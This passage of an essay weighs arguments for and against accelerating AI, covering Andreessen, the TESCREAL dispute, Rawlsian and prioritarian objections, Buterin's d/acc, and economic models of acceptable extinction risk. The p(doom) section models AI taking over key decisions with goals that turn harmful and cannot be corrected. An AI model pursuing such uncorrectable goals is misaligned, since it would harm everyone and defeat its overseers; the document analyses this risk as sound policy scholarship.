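Many utilitarians think neither distinction matters in itself. On this view, a death from delay can be as bad as a death by shooting, but calling both "murder" would make the word cover far more than Andreessen wants. It would include buying a new car instead of giving the money to a malaria charity, and a venture capitalist's choice to back a game studio instead of a vaccine company, although Andreessen considers innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic".

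The murder charge would cover AI developers too. Suppose a company believes that its next system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll of releasing it is 82 million, more than die from all causes in a year. If imposing a pause that one expects to lead to deaths is murder, it's hard to see why releasing this system isn't. If anything, the company's position is worse than the regulator's, because its own product would cause the deaths, whereas the patients affected by a pause were already ill.

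The obvious answer is that people impose risks on each other all the time. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, but we don't call driving murder, because the risk from any one journey is tiny, almost everyone benefits from the roads, and the law limits how people drive. AI developers can use the same defence if the risk from their systems is also tiny. How tiny it has to be depends on how many lives would be lost to delay. If a year's delay would lead to 3 million deaths, the delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by at least about 0.04 percentage points. Economists have since examined such trade-offs formally.

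Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, so he presumably thinks, like Verdon, that this risk is close to zero. But his opponents disagree with him about how dangerous AI is, and calling them murderers doesn't help settle that.

He has a point about unseen victims. When a drug injures people, they and their families can complain, but people who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until its maker supplied better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Kelsey would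 have been right to ask for the evidence even if the drug had proved harmless, because delaying a sedative did patients little harm. She would have needed a much stronger reason to delay the only treatment for a deadly disease.

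## 2023 to 2026: objections from freedom and distribution

Some of Andreessen's critics say that even a correct count of future lives leaves out who gets the benefits, who bears the risks and who decides. These objections differ in strength. An objection defeats the population-counting argument only if the conclusion fails however many future people there would be. If enough future people could outweigh the objection, it is only one consideration among others, and a defender of the argument can always suppose more people.

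### People as a number to raise

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in Truthdig in December 2023 that both e/acc and longtermism treat population growth as a sign of progress, calling them "pro-population and extremely growthist". On Torres's account, supporters of e/acc want to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value, which rises with the number of people having pleasant experiences. Torres calls their quarrel a family dispute because both would fill the galaxies with as many people as possible, and considers both movements equally dangerous.

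Torres's evidence is stronger against the longtermists than against e/acc. Torres quotes William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who wrote that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation "that is twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". For e/acc, Torres cites the line about "pro-population growth policies" that Fridman read out to Verdon, which is not a claim that value rises in proportion to population.

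The complaint about headcount applies to anyone who cites 50 billion people as an achievement in itself, but not to MacAskill, who adds the condition that people be well off. Headcount rises whether the added people are happy or wretched, whereas the total view counts misery as a negative.

The American philosopher John Rawls had made a deeper version of the complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because she is the one who benefits. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about society in the same way, setting one person's pain against another person's gain as if both belonged to a single life. The total view implies that, other things being equal, it would be better if someone with 60 units of welfare left died and a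 new person with 61 took his place. The person who died would have a serious complaint, but the total view gives it no weight beyond the 60 units he lost.

If people matter because they have claims on us, a delay that prevents a trillion births wrongs nobody, since people who never exist have no claims. Those who are alive in 2150 will still have a claim not to inherit a ruined planet. If all moral reasons come from claims, the argument fails, but anyone who holds this view also has to explain what claim the victims have in Parfit's non-identity problem. A more moderate view is that extra lives make the world better, but nobody may create them by overriding the claims of existing people. On that view, the argument fails if, and only if, haste would violate such a claim.

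The writer R.U. Sirius objects to the counting itself. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius says that using statistics to value experience is "about as alienated from experience as you can get". This goes too far. A famine relief agency counts the hungry because each of them matters, and it would help fewer people without counting them.

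Ozy Brennan also defends longtermists in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, pointing out that hardly anyone could hold ordinary views about climate change without caring about people who don't exist yet. This is a sound reply to anyone who would ignore the future altogether, but wanting future people to live well isn't a reason to want more of them.

Brennan adds that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists sacrificing living people for hypothetical ones. Large longtermist funders mostly divide their money between charities for the present and for the future, and Torres's complaints include fundraising and advising governments. The defence is fair, but it applies to longtermists, many of whom want AI to develop more slowly.

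### The dispute over TESCREAL

TESCREAL, the acronym in Brennan's title, was coined by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one bundle of ideas. They made their case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Their central claim, as Gebru's research institute DAIR puts it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

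Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, and from the 1990s genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the other movements in the bundle inherited this project and the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. They base this on the movements' own writings, histories of eugenics, and reporting on who funds whom.

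E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres regards it as a variant and notes that Verdon named his company Extropic after the extropians. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the label. According to Truthdig, he was described for a while on his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList".

The total view gives a unit of welfare the same weight no matter who has it, so it doesn't support favoring clever people over others. The charge of favoring clever people applies more strongly to valuing minds for what they discover, as Verdon did in 2026.

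James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory in a written reply from the left. They say it treats varied philosophies as one, and they want a left-wing futurism instead. Brennan likewise complains that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on effective altruism's online forum, applies the critics' method to them, tracing their rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

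Whether more good lives make a better world doesn't depend on which ancestry is correct. Membership of the bundle also doesn't predict how fast someone thinks AI should be developed. Jaiswal's list of the bundle's influential figures includes both Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, who disagree about this.

The paper's objection to "unscoped" systems is more useful here. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should and shouldn't be used for. They recommend building systems with a definite purpose. If such systems could deliver most of the medical benefits that people expect from AGI, fewer people would die because of a delay to AGI, though some still might.

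### A sum ignores who has the welfare

Compare two futures, each with ten billion people.

| Future | Richest 1 billion | Other 9 billion | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 60 each | 60 each | 600 billion |
| Concentrated gains | 420 each | 20 each | 600 billion |

The total view ranks the two futures as equally good. If the richest billion had 421 units of welfare each in the second future, the total view would rank that future higher, although nine-tenths of the population would have a third of the welfare they would have in the first.

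Utilitarians can partly answer this objection by pointing out that the table shows welfare, not money. An extra $1,000 does far more for a family living on $2,000 a year than for one living on $200,000, so raising total welfare is a strong reason to share money out. But this reason holds only if the rich gain little from their extra money. If AI could give them much longer lives or greatly expanded minds, as Bostrom imagined, the richest billion might really reach 420.

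Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit gave its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture. A prioritarian can still add up welfare across people, but first gives each further unit a person has less weight than the one before. Suppose each life counts for the square root of its welfare. The future with shared gains then scores about 77 billion and the one with concentrated gains about 61 billion. For the two to score equally, the richest billion in the concentrated future would need about 1,385 units each instead of 420.

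Prioritarianism makes it harder to justify sacrificing the worst off, but a large enough future population can still outweigh their loss. Suppose a policy for speeding up AI would reduce the nine billion poorer people from 20 units each to 1, but would also create extra people with 60 units each. On the total view, just under three billion extra people would make up for the loss. On this prioritarian formula, it would take about four billion. Any version that counts every new good life as a gain, and counts lives at the same level equally, has the same weakness.

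Rawls bases his just savings principle on what people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. They would want each generation to save something for the next, at a rate they could wish all earlier generations had followed. These savings include knowledge and culture as well as machines and money. Poor societies should save less and richer ones more. The purpose is to establish and maintain just institutions. Once these are secure, Rawls thinks net saving may stop, because a good society doesn't need great wealth.

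Rawls developed the principle partly because he thought utilitarianism could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake of much richer later ones. On his view, we owe our successors a fair society and the means to maintain it, but we don't owe anyone the largest possible population. If he is right, the population-counting argument fails, because no number of additional people increases what we owe. But his method assumes that the people making the agreement exist in some generation or other, so it doesn't show that extra lives have no value. A defender of the total view will say that Rawls excluded those lives from the start.

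Rawls doesn't supply a general case against AI either. A country where children die for lack of clinics still needs to save, and he allows inequalities that benefit the worst off. If AI raised the poorest people from 15 units to 20 while others rose to 420, he could accept that over having no AI, provided no fairer arrangement would leave the poorest better off.

### Who gains from unconstrained AI

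How closely the future will resemble the table's second row is an empirical question. In a *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), Chinasa Okolo argues that unregulated acceleration serves private interests and proposes "public interest AI" instead, meaning more equitable, sustainable and democratically accountable development. In an earlier chapter, *Addressing global inequity in AI development* (2023), Okolo warned that the companies that build and deploy AI stand to take much of the profit, which matters most for countries with few such companies.

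Poorer countries often supply the labour instead. Brookings' *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* cites *Time* magazine's finding that Kenyan workers who trained content filters for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour, labelling 150 to 250 passages of graphic text per nine-hour shift. Their pay shows that they had little bargaining power, but not that they would have been better off without the work or that slower development would have raised their pay.

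In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the economy as a whole. They belong to the "post-growth" school, whose members want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within ecological limits instead of ever-higher output. In response to computer scientists' worry about whether AI will follow human values, they argue that companies competing for profit and growth can't be expected to build AI that serves those values, because the economy itself doesn't serve them. They worry more about e/acc's faith in markets than its faith in technology, and accuse the movement of ignoring the need for social innovation.

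In their own data, they compared job satisfaction and meaning across the same 417 occupations with how exposed each job was to automation. On 2013 estimates, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. On 2023 estimates, which account for language models, that relationship weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are among those exposed. If people lose work they value, higher output may not compensate them. But exposure only means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, and a therapist might be glad to have software write up her notes.

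Their boldest claim is that developing AGI in an economy devoted to growth would train the AI itself to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. They don't establish this. A company that wants higher profits can train a model to be polite and cautious, just as a profit-seeking hospital can employ kind nurses. It is more plausible that such an economy would give companies incentives to cut corners on safety.

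As remedies, they propose a job guarantee, wealth taxes, caps on the resources AI uses and democratic ownership of companies. They also want to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to an extreme. Someone who satisfices about population would want enough people for a flourishing world and see no loss in stopping there. This rejects the argument's premise that value keeps rising with the number of people, but it will persuade only readers who already doubt that premise.

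Andreessen's reply that consumers gain most from innovation is a serious one. His manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. A phone app that gave competent medical advice for a few cents could help a Kenyan villager far more than it enriched its owner.

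But Nordhaus measured an economy in which competitors could usually copy a good idea before long. Lu (2026), in *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点*, a Chinese-language talk, predicts that accelerated AI could bring down capitalism. He argues that governments had time to adapt to railways and electric power, which took decades to build, whereas a few American firms gained control of the leading AI models, computing power and data within several years. Lu expects wages to keep falling as a share of income, and observes that a universal basic income would leave the same firms owning everything. He treats China's state-led development as healthier, which is too generous, because a state can also concentrate power.

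Some critics also suspect that the philosophy exists to protect fortunes. Citation Needed asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these movements and then decided that their wealth was indefensible. It's a good question to put to Andreessen, but a selfish motive wouldn't make his argument unsound, and the objections about distribution don't depend on his motives. They show that a larger total can hide a bad outcome, which is a reason to tax and redistribute, and possibly also a reason to slow down.

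### The freedom to have few children

If the world is better with more people in it, couples who stop at one child, or have none, are withholding something valuable. A government that measured progress by population might make them have more. Romania did this in 1966, when Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime banned abortion for most women and restricted contraception. The birth rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell again as people found ways around the law. Thousands of women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989.

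Most people would reject a policy of compelling people to have children, even if every child it produced had a good life. Officials may not weigh a woman's right to decide whether to become pregnant against a population target. This objection defeats any argument for compulsion, but not the argument against slowing AI, because AI development doesn't require anyone to have children. The founders of e/acc haven't proposed compulsion either, although the phrase "pro-population growth policies" is vague enough to need a limit.

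Respecting people's freedom to choose how many children they have makes it harder to reach the large numbers of future lives, because couples in rich countries mostly choose small families. Most of the extra lives might have to be those of artificial minds.

AI might also make reproductive freedom more secure. MacAskill suggests that AGI could make up for the shortage of workers and researchers in a shrinking population. A society that could rely on AI for this work would have less reason to press women to have children. This supports the accelerationists' case, but, like Jones's similar argument, it gives little reason to hurry.

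### Consent to the risk

A handful of companies decide how quickly to build the most capable AI systems, and if something goes badly wrong, people who never agreed to the risk will suffer. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* reports Pew Research Center findings that most Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and that more of them are worried than excited about AI. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 percent for the United States.

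Medicine shows why expected value alone can't justify imposing a risk on people. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would do a patient more good than harm still needs her consent, and he certainly can't operate without it because other people would benefit. By analogy, an executive who calculates that AI will probably do immense good doesn't gain the right to risk eight billion lives, even if he also counts the benefits to trillions of future people.

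If the objection requires everyone's agreement, though, it would forbid almost everything, since one objector could stop a power station or an airport. People who die waiting for a cure haven't consented to a pause, and future generations can't consent to either pausing or continuing. A more reasonable requirement is that people who bear a grave risk should have a say through institutions that can refuse it, and that those creating the risk should have to justify it to them.

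This objection defeats the claim that companies may go ahead simply because the total benefits outweigh the harms. But it doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed. If voters in a well-informed democracy chose to develop AI quickly, the objection would have much less force, although citizens of other countries would still be exposed to the risks. A poll showing that people want more control is also not the same as a vote for delay.

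### Concentrated power

On the total view, freedom matters only for its effect on welfare. A dictatorship that kept a trillion people comfortable could rank above a free world of ten billion. Anyone who thinks such a dictatorship would be unacceptable however many people it kept comfortable has a reason to reject the argument outright. Everyone else can count lasting tyranny as a catastrophe, alongside extinction, when calculating expected value.

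Several critics think AI is already concentrating power. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes investment in AI as "hoarding power for the few". In May 2026 CounterPunch, an American left-wing magazine, called the industry a "state-capital oligopoly". It pointed to public subsidies and to a Brookings report that federal commitments to AI had risen to $7.2 billion, up 966 percent from 2024, with the Pentagon responsible for nearly all of it. If this is right, AI can hardly be left to the market, because the government is already a large customer and funder.

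The founders of e/acc also fear concentrated power. Bayeslord's horror of a worldwide panopticon was one of the movement's starting points. But while these critics fear companies that nobody can restrain, the founders see the danger in the government that would restrain them.

### Buterin's proposal

In *My techno-optimism*, published six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. He makes an exception for AI, because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours and might even end humanity. He also worries that AI could strengthen dictators by replacing the soldiers and officials they depend on, who might refuse orders.

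Buterin asks of each technology whether it makes attack or defence easier. He thinks people are freer and safer where defence has the advantage, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. He recommends speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. These include cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster vaccines to protect against pandemics, and better cryptography to protect against hackers. One form of cryptography he recommends is zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. Against misinformation, he likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter that publishes a correction when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

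Buterin calls this programme "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. It can also stand for "differential", because the programme resembles the differential progress that Ord favours. Buterin says that an accelerationist can regard d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

He also reports nine informal online polls that asked people to choose between delaying highly advanced AI by ten years and letting a single group monopolise it. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Delay won every time. His followers don't represent the general public, and many of them joined a blockchain community because they distrust central authority, but they are the sort of people e/acc hopes to attract.

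The proposal is most convincing for pandemics, because defences such as air filters are unlikely to be useful for attack. It's least helpful for frontier AI, because the same model can find software flaws for engineers who want to repair them and thieves who want to exploit them. Buterin seems to have recognised this. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested making AI developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that proved insufficient, building the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He accepts that delay has serious downsides, but would still support it in an emergency.

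Buterin disputes that hurrying every technology is the way to protect future lives, though he does not dispute that those lives have value. This objection weakens premise 4, the claim that nothing people gain by delay outweighs the loss. But someone certain that AI was safe could accept his whole list of defensive technologies and still want AI as soon as possible.

### Whether acceleration spreads power

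Accelerationists reply that their own programme would spread power. Verdon describes e/acc as "emergent altruism", which works from the bottom up by "placing economic power and agency in the hands of the meek". In practice this means open-source AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer can't then raise the price, read users' conversations or withdraw the model from people it dislikes. Accelerationists also argue that if one dangerous AGI appeared, a thousand good ones would be there to oppose it. Torres compares this argument to the National Rifle Association's slogan about good guys with guns.

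The comparison is unkind, but the problem behind it is real. Suppose a thousand groups each run a powerful system, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of using it for a catastrophic attack. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 63 percent. If the other systems stop 99 out of 100 attacks, the chance that one succeeds falls to about 1 percent. So the reply is sound where defenders can block nearly everything, as they often can with spam or fraud. With an engineered virus, defenders might have to protect every city, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

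Buterin also suspects, from his experience with Ethereum, that a balance among many AIs would be unstable. Ethereum's developers deliberately tried to keep any one company or piece of software from dominating their network, and found it a constant struggle.

Open weights also don't distribute chips. By Lu's figures, the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, China has about 25 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 5 percent. A faster race at the frontier requires more spending, so fewer developers can keep up. Someone who wanted to spread power might therefore prefer a slower frontier with open models following close behind. An accelerationist can answer that slowing the frontier requires an authority able to inspect data centres, and that this authority would be a new concentration of power. Both dangers are real, and we can't judge which is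 worse from the size of the future population.

Accelerationists also argue that safety rules protect the companies already in the lead. In 2023 Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans eliminated their legal competitors. Andreessen casts sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. For example, a rule that costs $10 million a year to comply with would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

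This is a good objection to badly designed rules. Legislators can exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as California did in its 2025 frontier AI law, which applies them only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pause is harder to design well. If every company has to stop training at once, the current leaders stay ahead, but if the limit applies only to the most capable models, the leaders' rivals can catch up.

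### Growth and the poor

The accelerationists' strongest reply is that the poor have gained enormously from economic growth. Brennan makes this point against Torres, who has called for growth to end. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and today 96 percent do. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty by today's standards. Brennan, who depends on a daily pill that costs pennies, thinks Torres should explain what would happen to premature babies in a society that gave up trying to control nature. If an objection to AI applies equally to vaccines and electricity, following it in 1800 would have been disastrous.

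O'Neill and colleagues can accept most of this history, since they oppose the pursuit of growth in rich countries and believe that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. But poor countries sell to rich ones and use medicines invented there, so slower growth in rich countries could still hurt people whose needs are far from met.

It's less clear that AI-driven growth would help the poor in the same way. In China, hundreds of millions of people left extreme poverty largely because factories and cities needed their labour. If machines can do most work more cheaply, employers will need less human labour. O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, predicting that the rich will use AI to replace workers and that it will make "a few people much richer and most people poorer". He may be wrong,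 since cheaper food and medicine could outweigh lost wages. But a Bangladeshi garment worker who lost her job would need either those lower prices or a share of the profits, and those profits might go to a foreign company that her government can't tax.

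## 2024 to 2026: how much extinction risk faster growth could justify

However people share the gains from AI, some level of extinction risk would be too high to accept in return. A few economists and philosophers have tried to work out where that limit lies. They weigh the chance that AI makes people richer or lets them live longer against the chance that it kills everyone, rather than counting future lives. None of them sets out to defend e/acc, but one of their results comes closer to a formal population-counting argument than anything the movement's founders wrote.

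### How long to run a risky AI

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024; first version Jones, 2023), Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year while it runs, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long people should run it before they switch it off for good.

To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If the AI runs for T years, consumption per person rises from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The survivors then keep that level of consumption forever. Expected welfare is

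e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0 × e^(gT)).

N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c. Being dead counts as zero. Each further year of running the AI puts everyone's life at risk for the sake of higher consumption, and Jones shows that this is worthwhile until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N has dropped out, just as the size of the future population dropped out of Bostrom's 2003 rule.

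Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and puts consumption at around $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is now about 6. With growth (g) at 10 percent a year and extinction risk (δ) at 1 percent a year, people should run the AI until v reaches g/δ, which is 10. If the risk were 2 percent a year, g/δ would be 5. Since v is already above that, they should never switch the AI on.

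A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How quickly its value rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If today's US consumption is set at 1, a γ of 1 (log utility) gives u(c) = 6 + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. A γ of 2 gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units of welfare, doubling it again adds 0.25, and welfare stays below 7 however high consumption rises.

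Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57 percent. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent are below.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

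Log utility would justify a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, while slightly more curvature in the utility function would justify almost none of that risk. Jones doesn't offer any of these figures as advice. He says that his two values for the yearly risk are "completely made up", and with log utility, switching from the lower value to the higher one changes the result from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it.

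The same formulas imply that poorer people should accept a higher risk of extinction in return for faster growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent. But they can't each choose their own level of risk, because an AI that caused extinction would kill them both.

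### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then considers a single gamble in which people either adopt the AI, with a one-time chance of extinction, or do without it forever. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If γ is 2, the gamble is worth taking only when the risk is below 4.9 percent. Even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because people today are already close to the ceiling on welfare.

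Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. If the AI also halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Most of the increase comes from discounting future welfare more slowly. In Jones's figures, deaths and impatience together reduce the weight of future welfare by 2 percent a year, so a steady stream of welfare is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5 percent and raises the value to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people could accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything for the longer lives alone.

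These sums include people not yet born. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. When he discounts the future less, the results become extreme. In one case, the weight of future welfare falls by 0.55 percent a year without the AI and by 0.05 percent with it. The future with the AI is then worth about eleven times as much, so a risk of up to 91 percent is acceptable, even though consumption has a ceiling. Jones explains that "we value the large number of future generations", who would also live longer.

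This is close to a population-counting argument for taking the risk, although Jones isn't urging anyone to hurry. The argument depends on two assumptions that an accelerationist would have to defend. One is that the population can keep growing exponentially. Growing half a percentage point faster for 10,000 years would make it about 5 × 10^21 times as large as it would otherwise be. Jones shows with another example that the basic point holds without such growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population doubles once and stays there. The acceptable risk is then 50 percent, which is still enormous but well below 91 percent.

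Jones's other, more important assumption is that the choice is between AI now and no AI ever, so refusing the gamble denies longer lives to every later generation. If people could instead have a safer version of the same AI ten years later, those generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. The argument may then justify hardly any risk, even if it justifies a 50 percent risk when the alternative is never having AI. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further.

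### The economics of p(doom)

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first released in March 2025, divide it into steps. Let p1 be the probability that transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, is built; p2 the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions; p3 the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start; and p4 the probability that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. Then

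p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent. The two economists don't claim to know their real values. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

Their planner compares two futures. In one, AI never takes over and people survive indefinitely. In the other, AI takes over today, the economy grows much faster, and everyone dies after T years. The welfare in each is

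W0 = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−ρt) × u(C0 × e^(gt)) dt

WB = ∫ from 0 to T of e^(−ρt) × u(C0 × e^(Gt)) dt.

The integral means the planner adds up welfare over time. The number of years from now is t, ρ is the discount rate, C0 is consumption today, g is growth without AI takeover (1.75 percent a year), and G is growth with it. The utility function is u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where θ measures curvature, as Jones's γ does. When θ is 1.5, this becomes 2 × (1 − 1/√C), which never rises above 2.

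With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent after takeover and θ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest acceptable chance of extinction on the day of the takeover, assuming AI is safe forever afterward. The results below use the same growth and discount rates.

| Curvature (θ) | Earliest acceptable extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk |
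|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

Both figures for θ at 1.5 follow from the same result. Faster growth adds only about 0.28 percent to the planner's total, so she could give up at most that much in exchange for it. She could accept a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now, or she could accept losing everything after year 196, because discounting at 3 percent reduces the value of the future beyond that year to 0.28 percent of the whole.

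Growth adds so little because welfare starts at 99.5 percent of its maximum. The integrals yield 196 years only if C0 is about 47,000. Growiec and Prettner describe C as consumption divided by the minimum needed to stay alive, but 47,000 looks more like a person's spending in dollars. At that level, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If C0 is 16 instead, which gives the same value of life as Jones's model, extinction becomes acceptable after about 63 years and the highest acceptable immediate risk rises to about 16 percent.

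Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned p(doom) figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent. A planner who believed any of these executives would refuse to build the technology if the limit on acceptable extinction risk were 0.28 percent, but with a limit of 16 percent, her decision would depend on which executive she believed.

Another of their findings holds up better. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using the lower value of C0 that matches Jones's figure reduces this only to about 80 percent. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of consumption means living at each date as people would have lived about seven years earlier. A planner willing to make that sacrifice would also accept a seven-year delay that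 removed the same risk, since people could at least keep their present consumption while they waited. So even under log utility, which tolerates a 45 percent risk when the only alternative is to do without AI takeover forever, a delay of several years can be worth a 10-point reduction in risk.

Their answer to Jones's point about longer lives is less convincing. Jones's result comes mostly from preventing ordinary deaths, but they treat it as a reduction in the background risk of human extinction and reply that AI adds far more extinction risk than it could remove. About 1 percent of people die each year in Jones's model, whereas the natural risk of extinction is probably below one in 100,000 a year.

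### Bostrom's estimate for people now alive

Ordinary deaths are central to Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In 2003 he had said that speed matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, and he now tries to say how much. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

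Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People that age have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and if that never rose they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately therefore gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

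(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability of catastrophe. This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if it also made life twice as good.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing average years of life. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 a person can already expect, but hardly anyone would accept a 97 percent chance of dying tonight in exchange. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and some of his later calculations give extra years less value when a life is already long.

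He also lets people choose when to launch. In a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and the best delay depends on that proportion and the initial risk. The table, partly reproduced below, doesn't discount future years or allow for changes in the quality of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
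|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

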